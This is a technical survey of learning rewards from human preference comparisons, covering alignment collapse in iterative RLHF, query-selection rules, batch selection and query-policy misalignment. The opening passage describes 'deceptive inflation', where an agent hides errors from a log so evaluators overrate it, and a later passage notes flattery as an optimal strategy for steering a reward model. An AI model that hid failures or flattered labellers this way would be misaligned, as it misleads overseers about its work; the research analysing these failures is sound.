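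*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses labellers who see only part of what an agent does. In its examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log of the output. In "deceptive inflation", the agent hides errors from the log and the evaluator systematically overestimates how well it did. Suppose an installation works half the time, and the evaluator gives 5 points for a clean log and −5 for an error. If the agent logs errors honestly, it earns 0 on average. If it hides them and the evaluator takes a clean log as proof of success, it earns 5 every time, even though half the installations still fail.

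The opposite failure is "overjustification", in which the agent does something worse to avoid being underrated. By default, the installer in the example logs only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no installation. The agent can turn on detailed logging to prove it did the work, even though the evaluator would rather not read a long log. Both failures can happen even if the evaluator reasons carefully about what they see. As with the robot hand, more labels would not help unless the evaluator could also see more.

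### Alignment collapse

Repeated retraining may fail even when every label is correct. The policy produces the data for the next reward model, but an ordinary training algorithm treats the current reward model as fixed and ignores this effect. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that the policy can therefore keep exploiting blind spots in the reward model, however often people retrain it. They call this failure "alignment collapse".

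Their mathematical model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy moves first by choosing what to produce. The reward model then responds by fitting itself as closely as possible to labels on that output. A policy that took the response into account would maximise the score it gets after refitting. Gauthier and colleagues prove that this amounts to ordinary training with a different reward for each output $y$:

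$$\tilde r(y) = r(y) + \langle g, I(y) \rangle.$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward model's current score. The influence $I(y)$ is how the reward model's weights would change if $y$ counted slightly more in its training data. The vector $g$ is the direction of change in those weights that would most raise the average score of the policy's output. The added "steering" term is positive if training on $y$ would raise that average and negative if it would lower it.

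Calculating the term exactly is impractical for a large network, so their proposed method, foresighted policy optimisation, uses a simpler version:

$$r(y) - \gamma\,\bigl(r(y) - U(y)\bigr)\,\lVert \nabla r(y) \rVert^2.$$

$U(y)$ is the true value of the output, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, and the last factor measures how far a label on $y$ would move its own score. Suppose $\gamma$ times the last factor is 0.5. An output with a score of 8 and a true value of 5 drops to 6.5, while an output with a score and true value of 7 stays at 7. Ordinary training would favour the first output, but the corrected version favours the second.

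In practice, nobody knows $U$, so a second version estimates the error from how the reward model's scores changed in its last refit. If an output's score fell, the model had probably overrated it, so the correction lowers the score further. This "lookahead" version needs no extra labels.

Gauthier and colleagues tested the method in two artificial settings and on a small language model. In one artificial setting, the policy picks a point in a ten-dimensional space, and the point's true value peaks at a single location. The reward model is a network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, it gets five new examples and trains only on the latest 50. The ordinary policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away, while the policy with the correction settled close to it. Results were similar across five runs.

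The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt. The program picked one to train the policy on, and a scripted labeller compared it with a reference answer to update the reward model. After training, another language model compared the policies' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Excluding ties, the version that uses true values beat ordinary training in 63% of comparisons, and the lookahead version did so in 55%.

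These results are weaker support for the method than they look. The version that uses true values calculates its correction from the scripted labeller's judgements of all eight answers in every round, whereas ordinary training uses a judgement of only one. It therefore received 4,000 judgements against 500, and its better result may come from the extra information. The lookahead version makes a fairer comparison, but its advantage was small, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. Gauthier and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each policy also came from a single training run, and neither test accounts for variation between runs.

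The scripted labeller is also a problem because it was a frozen copy of the original language model and scored answers by the probability that model assigned them. The "true" preference was therefore largely a preference for text typical of the starting model. A policy that follows this preference closely may give better answers only because training has changed it less. Gauthier and colleagues don't report a comparison with the starting model that would settle this, and the win rates don't show that the ordinary policy had collapsed.

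Their own follow-up tests suggest simpler remedies. In the ten-dimensional task, either using a reward model with 256 units per layer or keeping every past example largely eliminated the collapse under ordinary training. Enlarging the store from 1 to 500 examples did not reliably help. These results suggest that the small reward model failed partly because it could not represent the true values and partly because it forgot earlier corrections when trained on new data. In the language-model experiment, only the reward model's final layer could learn, which probably made the model especially vulnerable.

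The theory has limits. It assumes that the reward model always has one best fit, but the researchers found that the mathematical condition behind this assumption failed at all 81 points they checked during training. They also prove that a simplified system can settle on a poor result, but in that system the reward model is linear and the policy produces only one output per round. Each output points in the same direction as the reward model's weight vector, so training on it can change the vector's length but never turn it towards the target. An agent that explores produces more varied clips, and comparisons between them can correct the reward model in many directions.

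For active reward modelling, the argument is therefore mainly against using small reward models and discarding old labels. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new behaviour would carry enough weight. Ibarz and colleagues kept all their labels and saw no lasting exploitation during online training. The two algorithms differ in too many other ways to attribute this result to keeping old labels, but it fits what Gauthier and colleagues found in their small task.

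Foresight can also be unsafe. The exact steering term rewards an output if training on it would raise the policy's average score, whether or not the higher scores are deserved. Gauthier and colleagues describe flattery as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model towards overestimates. The simpler correction avoids part of this danger by considering only each output's own score, but it still measures error against the labels. If a robot only appears to grasp an object and people label the clip a success, the correction treats a low score as an underestimate and raises it.

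## How can the most informative pair of clips be found?

Even when people label clips throughout training, they see only a tiny share of the possible pairs. An agent's 1,000 recent clips form 499,500 pairs, and the selection rule determines which 50 of them a person might compare in one sitting.

Most rules need several reward models that all fit the existing labels. Each model predicts the chance that the labeller will prefer the first clip in a pair. Suppose three models all predict 50% for pair A, perhaps because its clips are equally good, but predict 90%, 10% and 50% for pair B. Only a label on pair B would be evidence for some of the models over others, because their predictions for pair A are the same.

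Four common rules score these pairs as follows, where $p_m$ is the prediction of model $m$, $n$ is the number of models and $\bar p$ is their average prediction. The entropy of an answer in bits is $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain.

| Selection rule | Score | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | $h(\bar p)$ | 1 | 1 |
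| Volume removal | $1 - \bar p^2 - (1-\bar p)^2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ensemble disagreement | $\frac{1}{n}\sum (p_m - \bar p)^2$ | 0 | 0.107 |
| Mutual information | $h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum h(p_m)$ | 0 | 0.354 |

### Toss-ups and ignorance

Predictive entropy measures how uncertain the average prediction is. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, so both get the highest possible score. The rule favours any pair whose answer is hard to predict, whether because the reward models have learned too little or because the labeller would choose almost at random. More labels can reduce the uncertainty only in the first case.

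The problem comes from noise in the labels. If labellers always had a preference and never made mistakes, a reward model could predict 0% or 100% for every pair. Each $h(p_m)$ would then be zero, and entropy would equal mutual information.

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues used volume removal, which has the same weakness. The reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. Every possible set of weights starts with some probability. Each answer multiplies that probability by the chance that a labeller with those weights would have given that answer. This shrinks the total probability, and the method picks the query that should shrink it most. Sadigh and colleagues found that this method learned the reward faster in a simulated driving task than methods that did not choose their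 queries.

An answer on pair A halves the probability of all three models. Half the volume disappears, but the models are still equally likely, so the program has learned nothing. For two clips, the formula in the table simplifies to $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which is highest when $\bar p$ is 50% and falls as $\bar p$ approaches 0% or 100%. In this form, volume removal ranks pairs exactly as predictive entropy does.

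Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a pair of identical clips gets the highest possible score for volume removal. They argue that the rule had worked in practice because the search for the best query usually stopped at some other pair, which happened to be more informative. Even when the clips differ, the query can be nearly impossible to answer. If a robot could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, the rule would split the range in half by selecting a comparison between 4.9 and 5.1.

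### Disagreement and mutual information

Ensemble disagreement, the rule that Christiano and colleagues used, gives pair A a score of zero because the three predictions are the same. Mutual information gets there by subtraction. It starts with the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was right. For pair B, this gives

$$1 - \frac{0.469 + 0.469 + 1}{3} = 0.354 \text{ bits}.$$

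The result is how much we should expect to learn about the models from an answer. If the three models are equally likely, our uncertainty about which is right is $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits. If the labeller then prefers the first clip in pair B, Bayes' rule multiplies the models' probabilities by 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 and rescales them to 60%, 7% and 33%. This reduces the uncertainty by 0.354 bits, to 1.231. It would fall by the same amount if the labeller preferred the second clip.

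The two calculations agree because mutual information is symmetric. If $\theta$ stands for the reward model's weights and $y$ for the answer, then

$$I(\theta; y) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_y[H(\theta \mid y)] = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(y \mid \theta)].$$

The expression on the right is much easier to compute because it requires only the entropy of a two-way answer, whereas the middle one requires the entropy of a distribution over possibly thousands of weights.

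Disagreement and mutual information differ most on lopsided pairs, where the models strongly favour one clip on average. Suppose three models give the first clip a 99%, 99% and 70% chance of being preferred in one pair, and 70%, 50% and 30% in another. The first pair has lower disagreement (0.019 against 0.027) but higher mutual information (0.14 bits against 0.08). The labeller will probably give the expected answer, but an unexpected one would nearly rule out the two models that predicted 99%. A careless labeller might give that answer by mistake, so mutual information depends on a realistic assumption about errors, such as Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random. Neither rule helps when all the models make the same mistake, because their predictions then agree.

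In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues compared mutual information with volume removal on four tasks, using 100 randomly chosen reward functions. Learning the reward was faster with mutual information on every task. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to mutual-information queries than to volume-removal queries, and slightly fewer than to random queries. In a user study, 15 people answered queries about simulated driving and throwing, and 12 answered queries about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 queries from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. Participants found the mutual-information queries easier on all three tasks. In driving and throwing, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those queries. The user study did not include random queries, so it shows that mutual information is better than volume removal but not that either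 rule is better for people than choosing queries at random.

Mutual information can also be used to decide when to stop asking. If the effort each query takes is expressed in bits, the program can stop once every available query is expected to reveal fewer bits than it takes in effort. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is optimal. The information in different answers overlaps, so if the program kept asking, later queries couldn't make up the loss on average. The proof assumes that the available queries stay the same, so a program that stopped would have to check again whenever the agent produced new kinds of clips.

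### Looking for better behaviour

Mutual information counts every bit about the reward equally, including bits about which of two terrible behaviours is worse. Akrour and colleagues instead used the expected value of information, which measures how much a comparison should improve the agent's best behaviour. Their expert compares a new demonstration $u$ with the best one so far, $u^*$, and the agent keeps the winner. The score is the expected value of the winner:

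$$\text{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max(w \cdot u,\; w \cdot u^*)\right].$$

The average is over all reward weights $w$ that fit the earlier answers. Suppose three equally likely reward models all give the best demonstration so far 5 points. If they give a new one 8, 5 and 2 points, its score is (8 + 5 + 5) / 3 = 6, so the agent should gain one point from the comparison. If they instead give it 4, 2 and 0 points, its score is 5, and the agent gains nothing from the comparison, even though the models disagree about how bad the new demonstration is.

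Averaging over every set of weights that fits the earlier answers is too slow, so Akrour and colleagues used two sets. They fitted one as if the new demonstration had won and the other as if it had lost, then weighted each result by how easily it fit the earlier answers. In an artificial test with 1,000 options, this shortcut came close to a more direct estimate of the score. However, its advantage over random selection disappeared as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100. The score also covers only the next comparison, so it leaves out whether a query would help the agent find better behaviour later.

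Wilson and colleagues had two rules for choosing clips when learning a policy directly. The first shows the expert clips from two plausible policies if the clips differ by more than a threshold, but clips that are easy to tell apart may still be equally good. The second, expected belief change, adds up how far an answer would shift the probability of each policy, then averages that total over the possible answers. Applied to the three reward models above, it gives pair B a score of 0.53 and pair A a score of 0. Wilson and colleagues note that looking ahead this way takes a lot of computing.

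Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2015) proposed another rule, expected policy divergence, for a robot that asks an expert for numerical ratings. It favours queries whose answers are expected to change the policy most. This avoids asking for ratings that would make the reward model more certain without changing what the robot does.

### Fisher information

Statisticians have a long tradition of planning experiments to estimate unknown quantities as precisely as possible. Liu and colleagues describe how to apply it to comparisons when the reward is a weighted sum of features. If $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two clips' features and $p$ is the predicted chance that the labeller prefers the first clip, the Fisher information from the query is

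$$I(q) = p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}.$$

This matrix measures how much we can expect to learn from the answer about each weight and combination of weights. It is large when the clips differ a lot and the answer is hard to predict. It is zero for two copies of the same clip, because $\Delta\phi$ is then zero.

A "D-optimal" design picks the queries that maximise the logarithm of the determinant of the total information. If $J$ is the information already collected, one more query adds

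$$\ln\left(1 + p(1-p)\,s^2\right), \qquad s^2 = \Delta\phi^{\top} J^{-1} \Delta\phi.$$

Here $s^2$ approximates the variance of the predicted difference in reward. Suppose the reward depends on a robot's speed and height, and earlier labels have provided 10 units of information about speed but 1 about height. Two queries both have 50% predictions, but the clips differ by 1 in speed in the first query and by 1 in height in the second. The speed query adds 0.025 and the height query adds 0.223, about nine times as much.

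The factor $p(1-p)$ matters because a pair with a large $s^2$ can still be uninformative. If three reward models put the first clip ahead by 5, 10 and 15 points, they disagree widely about the gap, but all of them give that clip a more than 99% chance of winning, so we would learn almost nothing from the label. When $s^2$ is small, mutual information is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)s^2$, so it ranks pairs in almost the same order as the D-optimal rule.

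The D-optimal rule needs only one fitted reward model, but it treats that model's current estimates as roughly correct, and early in training they may be far off. Liu and colleagues also warn that researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep networks.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

All these rules depend on a good estimate of what the reward model doesn't know. When the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, a program can draw hundreds of plausible sets of weights directly. A neural network has too many weights for that, so researchers usually train an ensemble of networks, as Christiano and colleagues did. Each extra network requires more computation to train, so ensembles are small, and three or five networks give only a rough sample of the plausible reward functions.

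A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a range of plausible rewards for every behaviour. It predicts similar rewards for similar behaviours, and the range widens with distance from the behaviour people have judged. Daniel and colleagues fitted one to expert ratings. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, fitted one to comparisons, which removed the need to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. However, the computation needed to fit a standard Gaussian process rises steeply with the number of labels.

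Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, developed a method for neural networks called PreferenceEKF. It tracks uncertainty in only a few hundred directions instead of in every weight. The program first trains a network on eight labels and saves its weights at many points along the way. It then finds the main directions in which the weights moved. Any network it considers from then on has weights

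$$\theta = \theta_* + A z,$$

where $\theta_*$ is the trained network, the columns of $A$ are the chosen directions, and $z$ is a list of 200 numbers. The program keeps a Gaussian distribution over $z$, with a best estimate $\mu$ and a 200 × 200 table of uncertainties. For a network with 5,000 weights, the full table would have 25 million entries.

After each label, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects, updates the estimate:

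$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + K(y - \hat p).$$

The difference between the label $y$ and the predicted chance $\hat p$ measures how surprising the label is. The gain $K$ changes the estimate more in directions where it is still uncertain. The program never has to retrain on old labels. To choose the next query, it draws 100 networks from the distribution and calculates the mutual information for the pairs in its pool.

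Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 sets of recorded behaviour, including walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. A scripted labeller answered 60 queries per run and made deliberate mistakes. PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes, about a fifth as long as an ensemble of five networks. The slowest alternative, which repeatedly sampled values for the network's last layer, took 13 hours. Over the course of training, PreferenceEKF predicted new labels better than the ensemble and two other methods, and about as well as the slowest one. It still did best when every method used only five sampled models. Its predicted probabilities were well calibrated, although Zhou and Biyik checked this on only one task.

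Most of this advantage came from how PreferenceEKF fits the reward model, not from choosing queries. On a measure of how well each method predicted new labels throughout training, selection by mutual information improved the ensemble by 0.12 but PreferenceEKF by only 0.01, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). With selection, PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05. Subtracting its 0.01 gain implies that PreferenceEKF with random queries was still about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with selection.

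Of the three selection rules tested, mutual information worked best overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy, as the example of pairs A and B would suggest. With disagreement or entropy, PreferenceEKF did no better than with random queries. Although the methods' reward models differed in how well they predicted preferences, agents trained on them performed about equally well. PreferenceEKF is sensitive to its noise settings, and neither it nor the other methods fitted labels from a crowd well, probably because the labellers had different preferences.

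### Choosing a batch

A program could update its reward model after every answer and then search for the best next query, but people would have to wait between queries. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports that participants in an earlier study complained about how slowly such a system produced its queries. Choosing a batch of queries at once means fewer updates and lets several people label at the same time. But the program has to choose every query in the batch without knowing the answers to the others.

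Taking the top-scoring pairs often produces near-duplicates. If one pair scores highly, so does almost any pair that shows nearly the same two behaviours, and an agent that repeats itself produces many of them. Suppose a batch contains pair B and an exact copy of it. Each has a mutual information of 0.354 bits on its own, but together they provide only 0.572 bits, so the copy adds 0.218. A pair that scored 0.3 on an unrelated question would be a better second choice. Even 0.218 is probably too high, because it is calculated as if the labeller's errors on the two pairs were independent, and a person who misjudges a clip once may misjudge it again.

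Finding the best batch exactly is impractical because the program would have to consider every combination of answers, and 20 queries have more than a million. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) introduced several approximations. A simple approximation takes a few hundred high-scoring pairs, finds the two pairs most alike, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until the batch is small enough.

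Biyik and colleagues later got their best results with a determinantal point process, a way of drawing varied sets at random. The probability of drawing a set is proportional to the determinant of a matrix that combines each query's score with its similarity to the others. For two queries with scores $a$ and $b$ and a similarity of $S$, the determinant is

$$a^2 b^2 (1 - S^2).$$

Two queries with scores of 1 and a similarity of 0.95 get 0.098. Replacing one of them with a query that scores 0.6 but has a similarity of only 0.1 to the other gives 0.356, so the program is almost four times as likely to draw the more varied set. Choosing queries for diversity alone would also waste comparisons, because it would include pairs whose answers the reward model can already predict.

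A D-optimal design discourages duplicate queries without a separate similarity measure, because each query in the batch reduces the remaining uncertainty about similar ones. Christiano and colleagues' rule doesn't account for this overlap, so it can fill a batch with pairs that all show the same thing.

### Telling the labeller what to look for

A well-chosen query can still fail if the labeller pays attention to the wrong part of it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that first learn from a few demonstrations and then ask for comparisons, as in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020). For example, someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but forget about the distance to a person nearby. The robot then starts with a wrong idea of how much that distance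 matters and uses its first queries to correct the error.

Merker and colleagues first sort the task's features into those the robot learned well from the demonstrations, those it learned poorly, and those that are irrelevant. They use statistical patterns in the demonstrations and a language model's assessment of relevance. The robot keeps its estimates for the well-learned features and sets the irrelevant ones close to zero. For the poorly learned features, it discards what it learned and treats every value as equally plausible. Almost all the uncertainty is then about those features, so maximising ordinary mutual information selects clips that differ in them.

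The robot can also explain each query by naming the feature it is unsure about and asking the person to focus on it. It then interprets the answer as a judgement of that feature alone. If the two clips have the same value for the feature, the query has no mutual information, even if the clips differ in other ways.

In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, the corrected starting point beat standard mutual-information querying by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 configurations. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in one configuration. The explanations had mixed results. When the demonstrations had left only one feature poorly learned, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. The answers showed how people felt about that feature but not how to balance it against the others.

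Twelve people then tried the coffee task with and without the corrected starting point, and with and without explanations. After ten queries, the corrected starting point and the explanations had each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and each helped more when combined with the other. People found explained queries easier to answer but did not significantly prefer them overall. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature.

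The study's conditions were favourable because the researchers told participants what the robot should prioritise and gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features. In the simulations, the robot had to work out the list itself, and it sometimes discarded a well-taught feature by mistake, which gave it a worse starting point. The method also requires named features. A deep reward model that takes screen images as input has no list of these, so researchers would first need a way to express its uncertainty in words.

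## Should queries cover everything or follow the agent?

A label can improve the reward model without changing the agent's behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot can reach its charging station through a corridor, across a courtyard or over a building site. Three equally likely reward models all give the corridor 5 points and the building site less than −10, but they give the courtyard 4, 5 and 6 points respectively. The robot will avoid the building site whichever model is right, so a more precise score for the site wouldn't change its route. It only needs to learn whether the courtyard is better than the corridor.

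Selection rules that measure uncertainty about the reward can miss this. Suppose one query compares rubble with wet cement, both on the building site, and the models give the rubble clip a 90%, 10% and 50% chance of winning. Another query compares the corridor with the courtyard, and the models give the corridor a 73%, 50% and 27% chance. The building-site query has higher ensemble disagreement (0.107 against 0.036) and higher mutual information (0.354 bits against 0.107), so both rules would send it to the labeller, but neither answer would change the robot's route. If the labeller compared the corridor with the courtyard and preferred the courtyard, the courtyard's expected score would rise from 5 to 5.3 and the robot would switch to it.

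Choosing queries by their expected value of information would select the useful one, because this criterion counts only improvements in behaviour, but it is slow to compute. Researchers have looked for faster ways to keep queries relevant, and they disagree about how far queries should stray from the agent's current behaviour.

### Query-policy misalignment

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that people often label clips from outside the policy's visitation distribution, meaning the situations it currently reaches. They call this query-policy misalignment. It mainly affects off-policy algorithms, whose replay buffers contain behaviour that the agent stopped producing long ago. On-policy algorithms take their clips from recent behaviour.

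Hu and colleagues first showed the problem on a small navigation task. The agent starts near one corner of a square and has to reach the opposite corner as quickly as possible, moving at most one unit in each direction per step. A scripted labeller answered eight queries about five-step clips, one per feedback session. Every agent used PEBBLE, a popular off-policy algorithm in which the agent first explores without reward. Random querying and ensemble disagreement both tended to pick clips from places the policy no longer visited. Agents learned faster when the queries came from their latest clips.

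They then measured how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the queried clips on three simulated walking and running tasks. The likelihood was low for PEBBLE's usual queries. Restricting queries to recent clips raised both the likelihood and the agent's performance. They changed nothing else, so this is the cleanest evidence for their explanation.

Their full method, QPA, makes three changes to PEBBLE:

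- **Recent queries.** The program keeps the ten most recent runs in a separate buffer and draws pairs from it at random. It needs only one reward model, since it doesn't measure disagreement. For the robot-arm tasks, the buffer held 30 or 60 runs.
- **Hybrid replay.** An off-policy agent learns to predict the future reward from each action by practising on stored steps. If most of those steps are old, it gets little practice in the situations where new labels have just improved the reward model. QPA therefore takes half its samples from the whole replay buffer and half from the recent runs.
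- **Shorter clips.** The program cuts 20 shorter pairs out of each labelled pair and gives them the same label, which provides more training examples without more human work.

An error bound in their appendix explains the reasoning behind the first two changes:

$$\lVert Q_r - \hat Q \rVert_\pi \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

The left side is the average error in the agent's predictions of future reward, over the situations and actions that the current policy $\pi$ produces. On the right, $\epsilon$ is the reward model's average error over the same situations, $\alpha$ is the error the agent adds when it estimates future reward from the learned reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 per step can grow to an error of 1. Recent queries should reduce $\epsilon$, and hybrid replay should reduce $\alpha$. The bound doesn't include the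 reward model's errors elsewhere.

However, the bound only covers how well the agent evaluates its current policy. To improve, the agent also has to judge actions it rarely takes. The proof assumes the mix of situations stays the same from one step to the next, which suits steady walking better than a task with a beginning and an end. Hu and colleagues offer the bound as an intuitive explanation, not a tight guarantee.

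They tested QPA on six locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with five runs per task and a scripted labeller. PEBBLE chose its queries by ensemble disagreement. The table gives the final return for locomotion and the final success rate for the robot arm:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker run | 100 | 234 | 468 | 832 |
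| Cheetah run | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped walk | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped run | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid stand | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Door unlock | 2,000 | 74% | 80% | 100% |
| Drawer open | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |
| Door open | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

QPA led on all nine tasks, and on the two Walker tasks it roughly doubled PEBBLE's return. The robot-arm results are much weaker evidence because the gaps are five to seven percentage points, while success rates mostly varied by around 40 points between runs of the same method.

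Hu and colleagues also tried drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent runs. Performance on the locomotion tasks fell. They argue that old clips show high-reward behaviour only by chance, so labelling them wastes feedback. This is a good argument against querying old behaviour, but a replay buffer contains only what the agent has already done, so the experiment doesn't show whether people should label behaviour that the agent has not tried yet.

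The buffer can also be too small. With only five runs in it, the two clips in a pair are more likely to look alike, and performance did not always improve. QPA lost its advantage on the Quadruped run task when the buffer held 50 runs.

### Old clips that are still relevant

Age is only a rough guide to relevance. An agent may have done something 200 runs ago that it would still do today, and a recent run may include an experiment it has since dropped. In 2025, Feng, Jiang and colleagues, in *DUO*, proposed measuring relevance directly when generating the candidate queries, before any selection rule ranks them. Their program scores each stored run by the log-probability that the current policy would take the same actions:

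$$O(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The program then draws runs with probability proportional to how far their scores lie above the average. If the average score is −1,000, a run that scores −800 is twice as likely to be drawn as one that scores −900. The program never draws a run that scores below −1,000.

The program cuts the chosen runs into clips, pairs them at random, and drops any pair for which all three reward models favour the same clip. It ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest prediction. To avoid near-duplicates, it describes each pair by the step-by-step difference in predicted reward, groups similar pairs into clusters, and sends the pair nearest the centre of each cluster to the labeller.

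Feng and colleagues compared DUO with PEBBLE, QPA and three other methods on three locomotion and four robot-arm tasks. DUO generally did best, though it did slightly worse than QPA on Cheetah run. On Door open, all the methods reached about the same success rate, but DUO learned faster and used only about 2,760 labels, while the others used nearly their whole budget.

Part of this advantage comes from timing. The number of clusters varies, so DUO often uses fewer queries per session and spreads its labels over a longer stretch of training. When Feng and colleagues gave the other methods a similarly long schedule on Quadruped walk, all of them improved, but DUO still did better. They also had one person teach a simulated four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg, using 150 queries with DUO and 150 with PEBBLE. The DUO agent succeeded in all ten trials, while the PEBBLE agent could hardly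 stand. Because this experiment involved only one person and didn't include QPA, it provides little evidence on whether measuring relevance works better than simply using recent clips.

### When following the agent traps it

Suppose the delivery robot has never found the courtyard. It takes the corridor every time, and people compare slightly different ways of going through it. The reward model becomes very accurate about corridors, but the robot can't learn from any of these labels that the courtyard is better.

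Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) make this objection to QPA in *PB²*. In one of their navigation examples, the first four labels lead both QPA and their method to favour the upper left of the map. After 20 labels, the QPA agent is still stuck there, while their method has found a path to a region with a higher reward.

PB² trains three agents on one shared reward model. The first maximises the predicted reward. The other two also earn a bonus for behaving differently. A separate network predicts which agent produced a given situation, and the agent earns more when the prediction is right. An agent loses the bonus if its predicted return falls below 90% of the first agent's, so it can't earn the bonus by doing something useless. People then compare clips from different agents.

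The benefit was greatest with very few labels, but it was inconsistent. In open 2D navigation, PB² had an average return of −211 after four labels, compared with −406 for QPA. After ten labels, QPA was slightly ahead, at −112 compared with −127. The order was reversed in a maze, where QPA was ahead after eight labels (31 against 19) and PB² after 20 (146 against 111). These are averages of five runs that varied a lot.

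PB² and QPA performed about equally well on standard locomotion tasks with a perfect scripted labeller. Driss and colleagues then made the labeller answer at random whenever the two clips' returns were within 10% of each other. With this labeller, PB² reached about 750 on Walker walk and QPA about 400. Much of the advantage of varied behaviour may therefore come from giving people clips they can tell apart.

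Driss and colleagues also replaced the bonus with an ordinary ensemble, so that each agent maximised a different reward model. The agents came to behave similarly, and performance was close to QPA's. Networks trained on the same labels may converge on similar rewards, in which case their disagreement understates their uncertainty.

### Comparing the policies that could be best

A program can look beyond the agent's current behaviour without asking about everything. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, ask only about differences between policies that might turn out to be best. In their example, a robot can take four steps to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Walls leave only two routes worth considering. Both pass a cherry, neither reaches a pear, and they differ in whether the robot brings back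 an apple or some corn. The difference between their returns is

$$(\text{cherry} + \text{apple}) - (\text{cherry} + \text{corn}) = \text{apple} - \text{corn}.$$

The cherry cancels out and the pear never appears, so the robot needs two ratings instead of four.

On a larger task, the method, known as IDRL, works in three steps:

1. Draw several reward functions that fit the labels so far, and train a candidate policy for each.
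2. Find the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Choose the query whose answer should reduce that uncertainty most.

In the delivery example, no plausible reward function sends the robot over the building site, so no candidate goes there and no query about rubble could score well. If some plausible reward function favours the courtyard, a candidate can learn to cross it even though the current policy never does. Step 2 uses the difference in return rather than the probability of being best, because the choice between two policies doesn't matter if they are about equally good.

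In one test by Lindner and colleagues, simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The researchers measured regret, or how far a robot's return fell short of the best achievable, after 20 ratings of clips. For a swimming robot, regret was 2.4 with IDRL, 11.8 with random queries and 13.3 with queries chosen to reveal as much as possible about the reward. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. IDRL's reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall. IDRL's queries first covered clips near the start, where the first policies stayed, then moved along the corridor as the policies improved.

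Results were more mixed with deep networks and 1,400 comparisons per task. IDRL learned fastest on average over eight standard robot tasks. It was clearly better on Hopper but worse than random querying on HalfCheetah. It also took about 80 hours per run instead of 20, because it trained three extra policies. In the corridor, the program took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for simpler rules. Lindner and colleagues assume that experience is easy to collect and labels are hard to get, which is reasonable for a simulator but often not for a real robot.

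### Rewarding exploration

All of these rules can only choose among clips that some agent has produced. If the agent never does anything surprising, a person has nothing surprising to label. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore changed what the agent does. Their method, RUNE, adds a bonus to the reward wherever the reward models disagree:

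$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{mean}} + \beta_t\, r_{\text{std}}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t.$$

Here $r_{\text{mean}}$ and $r_{\text{std}}$ are the average and standard deviation of three models' rewards for a step. With $\beta_0 = 0.05$, the bonus is small. If the models give one action 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, its total with the bonus is about 0.512, which barely beats an action that all three rate at 0.51. The bonus also fades during training. At a decay rate $\rho$ of 0.0001, $\beta_t$ halves about every 6,900 steps.

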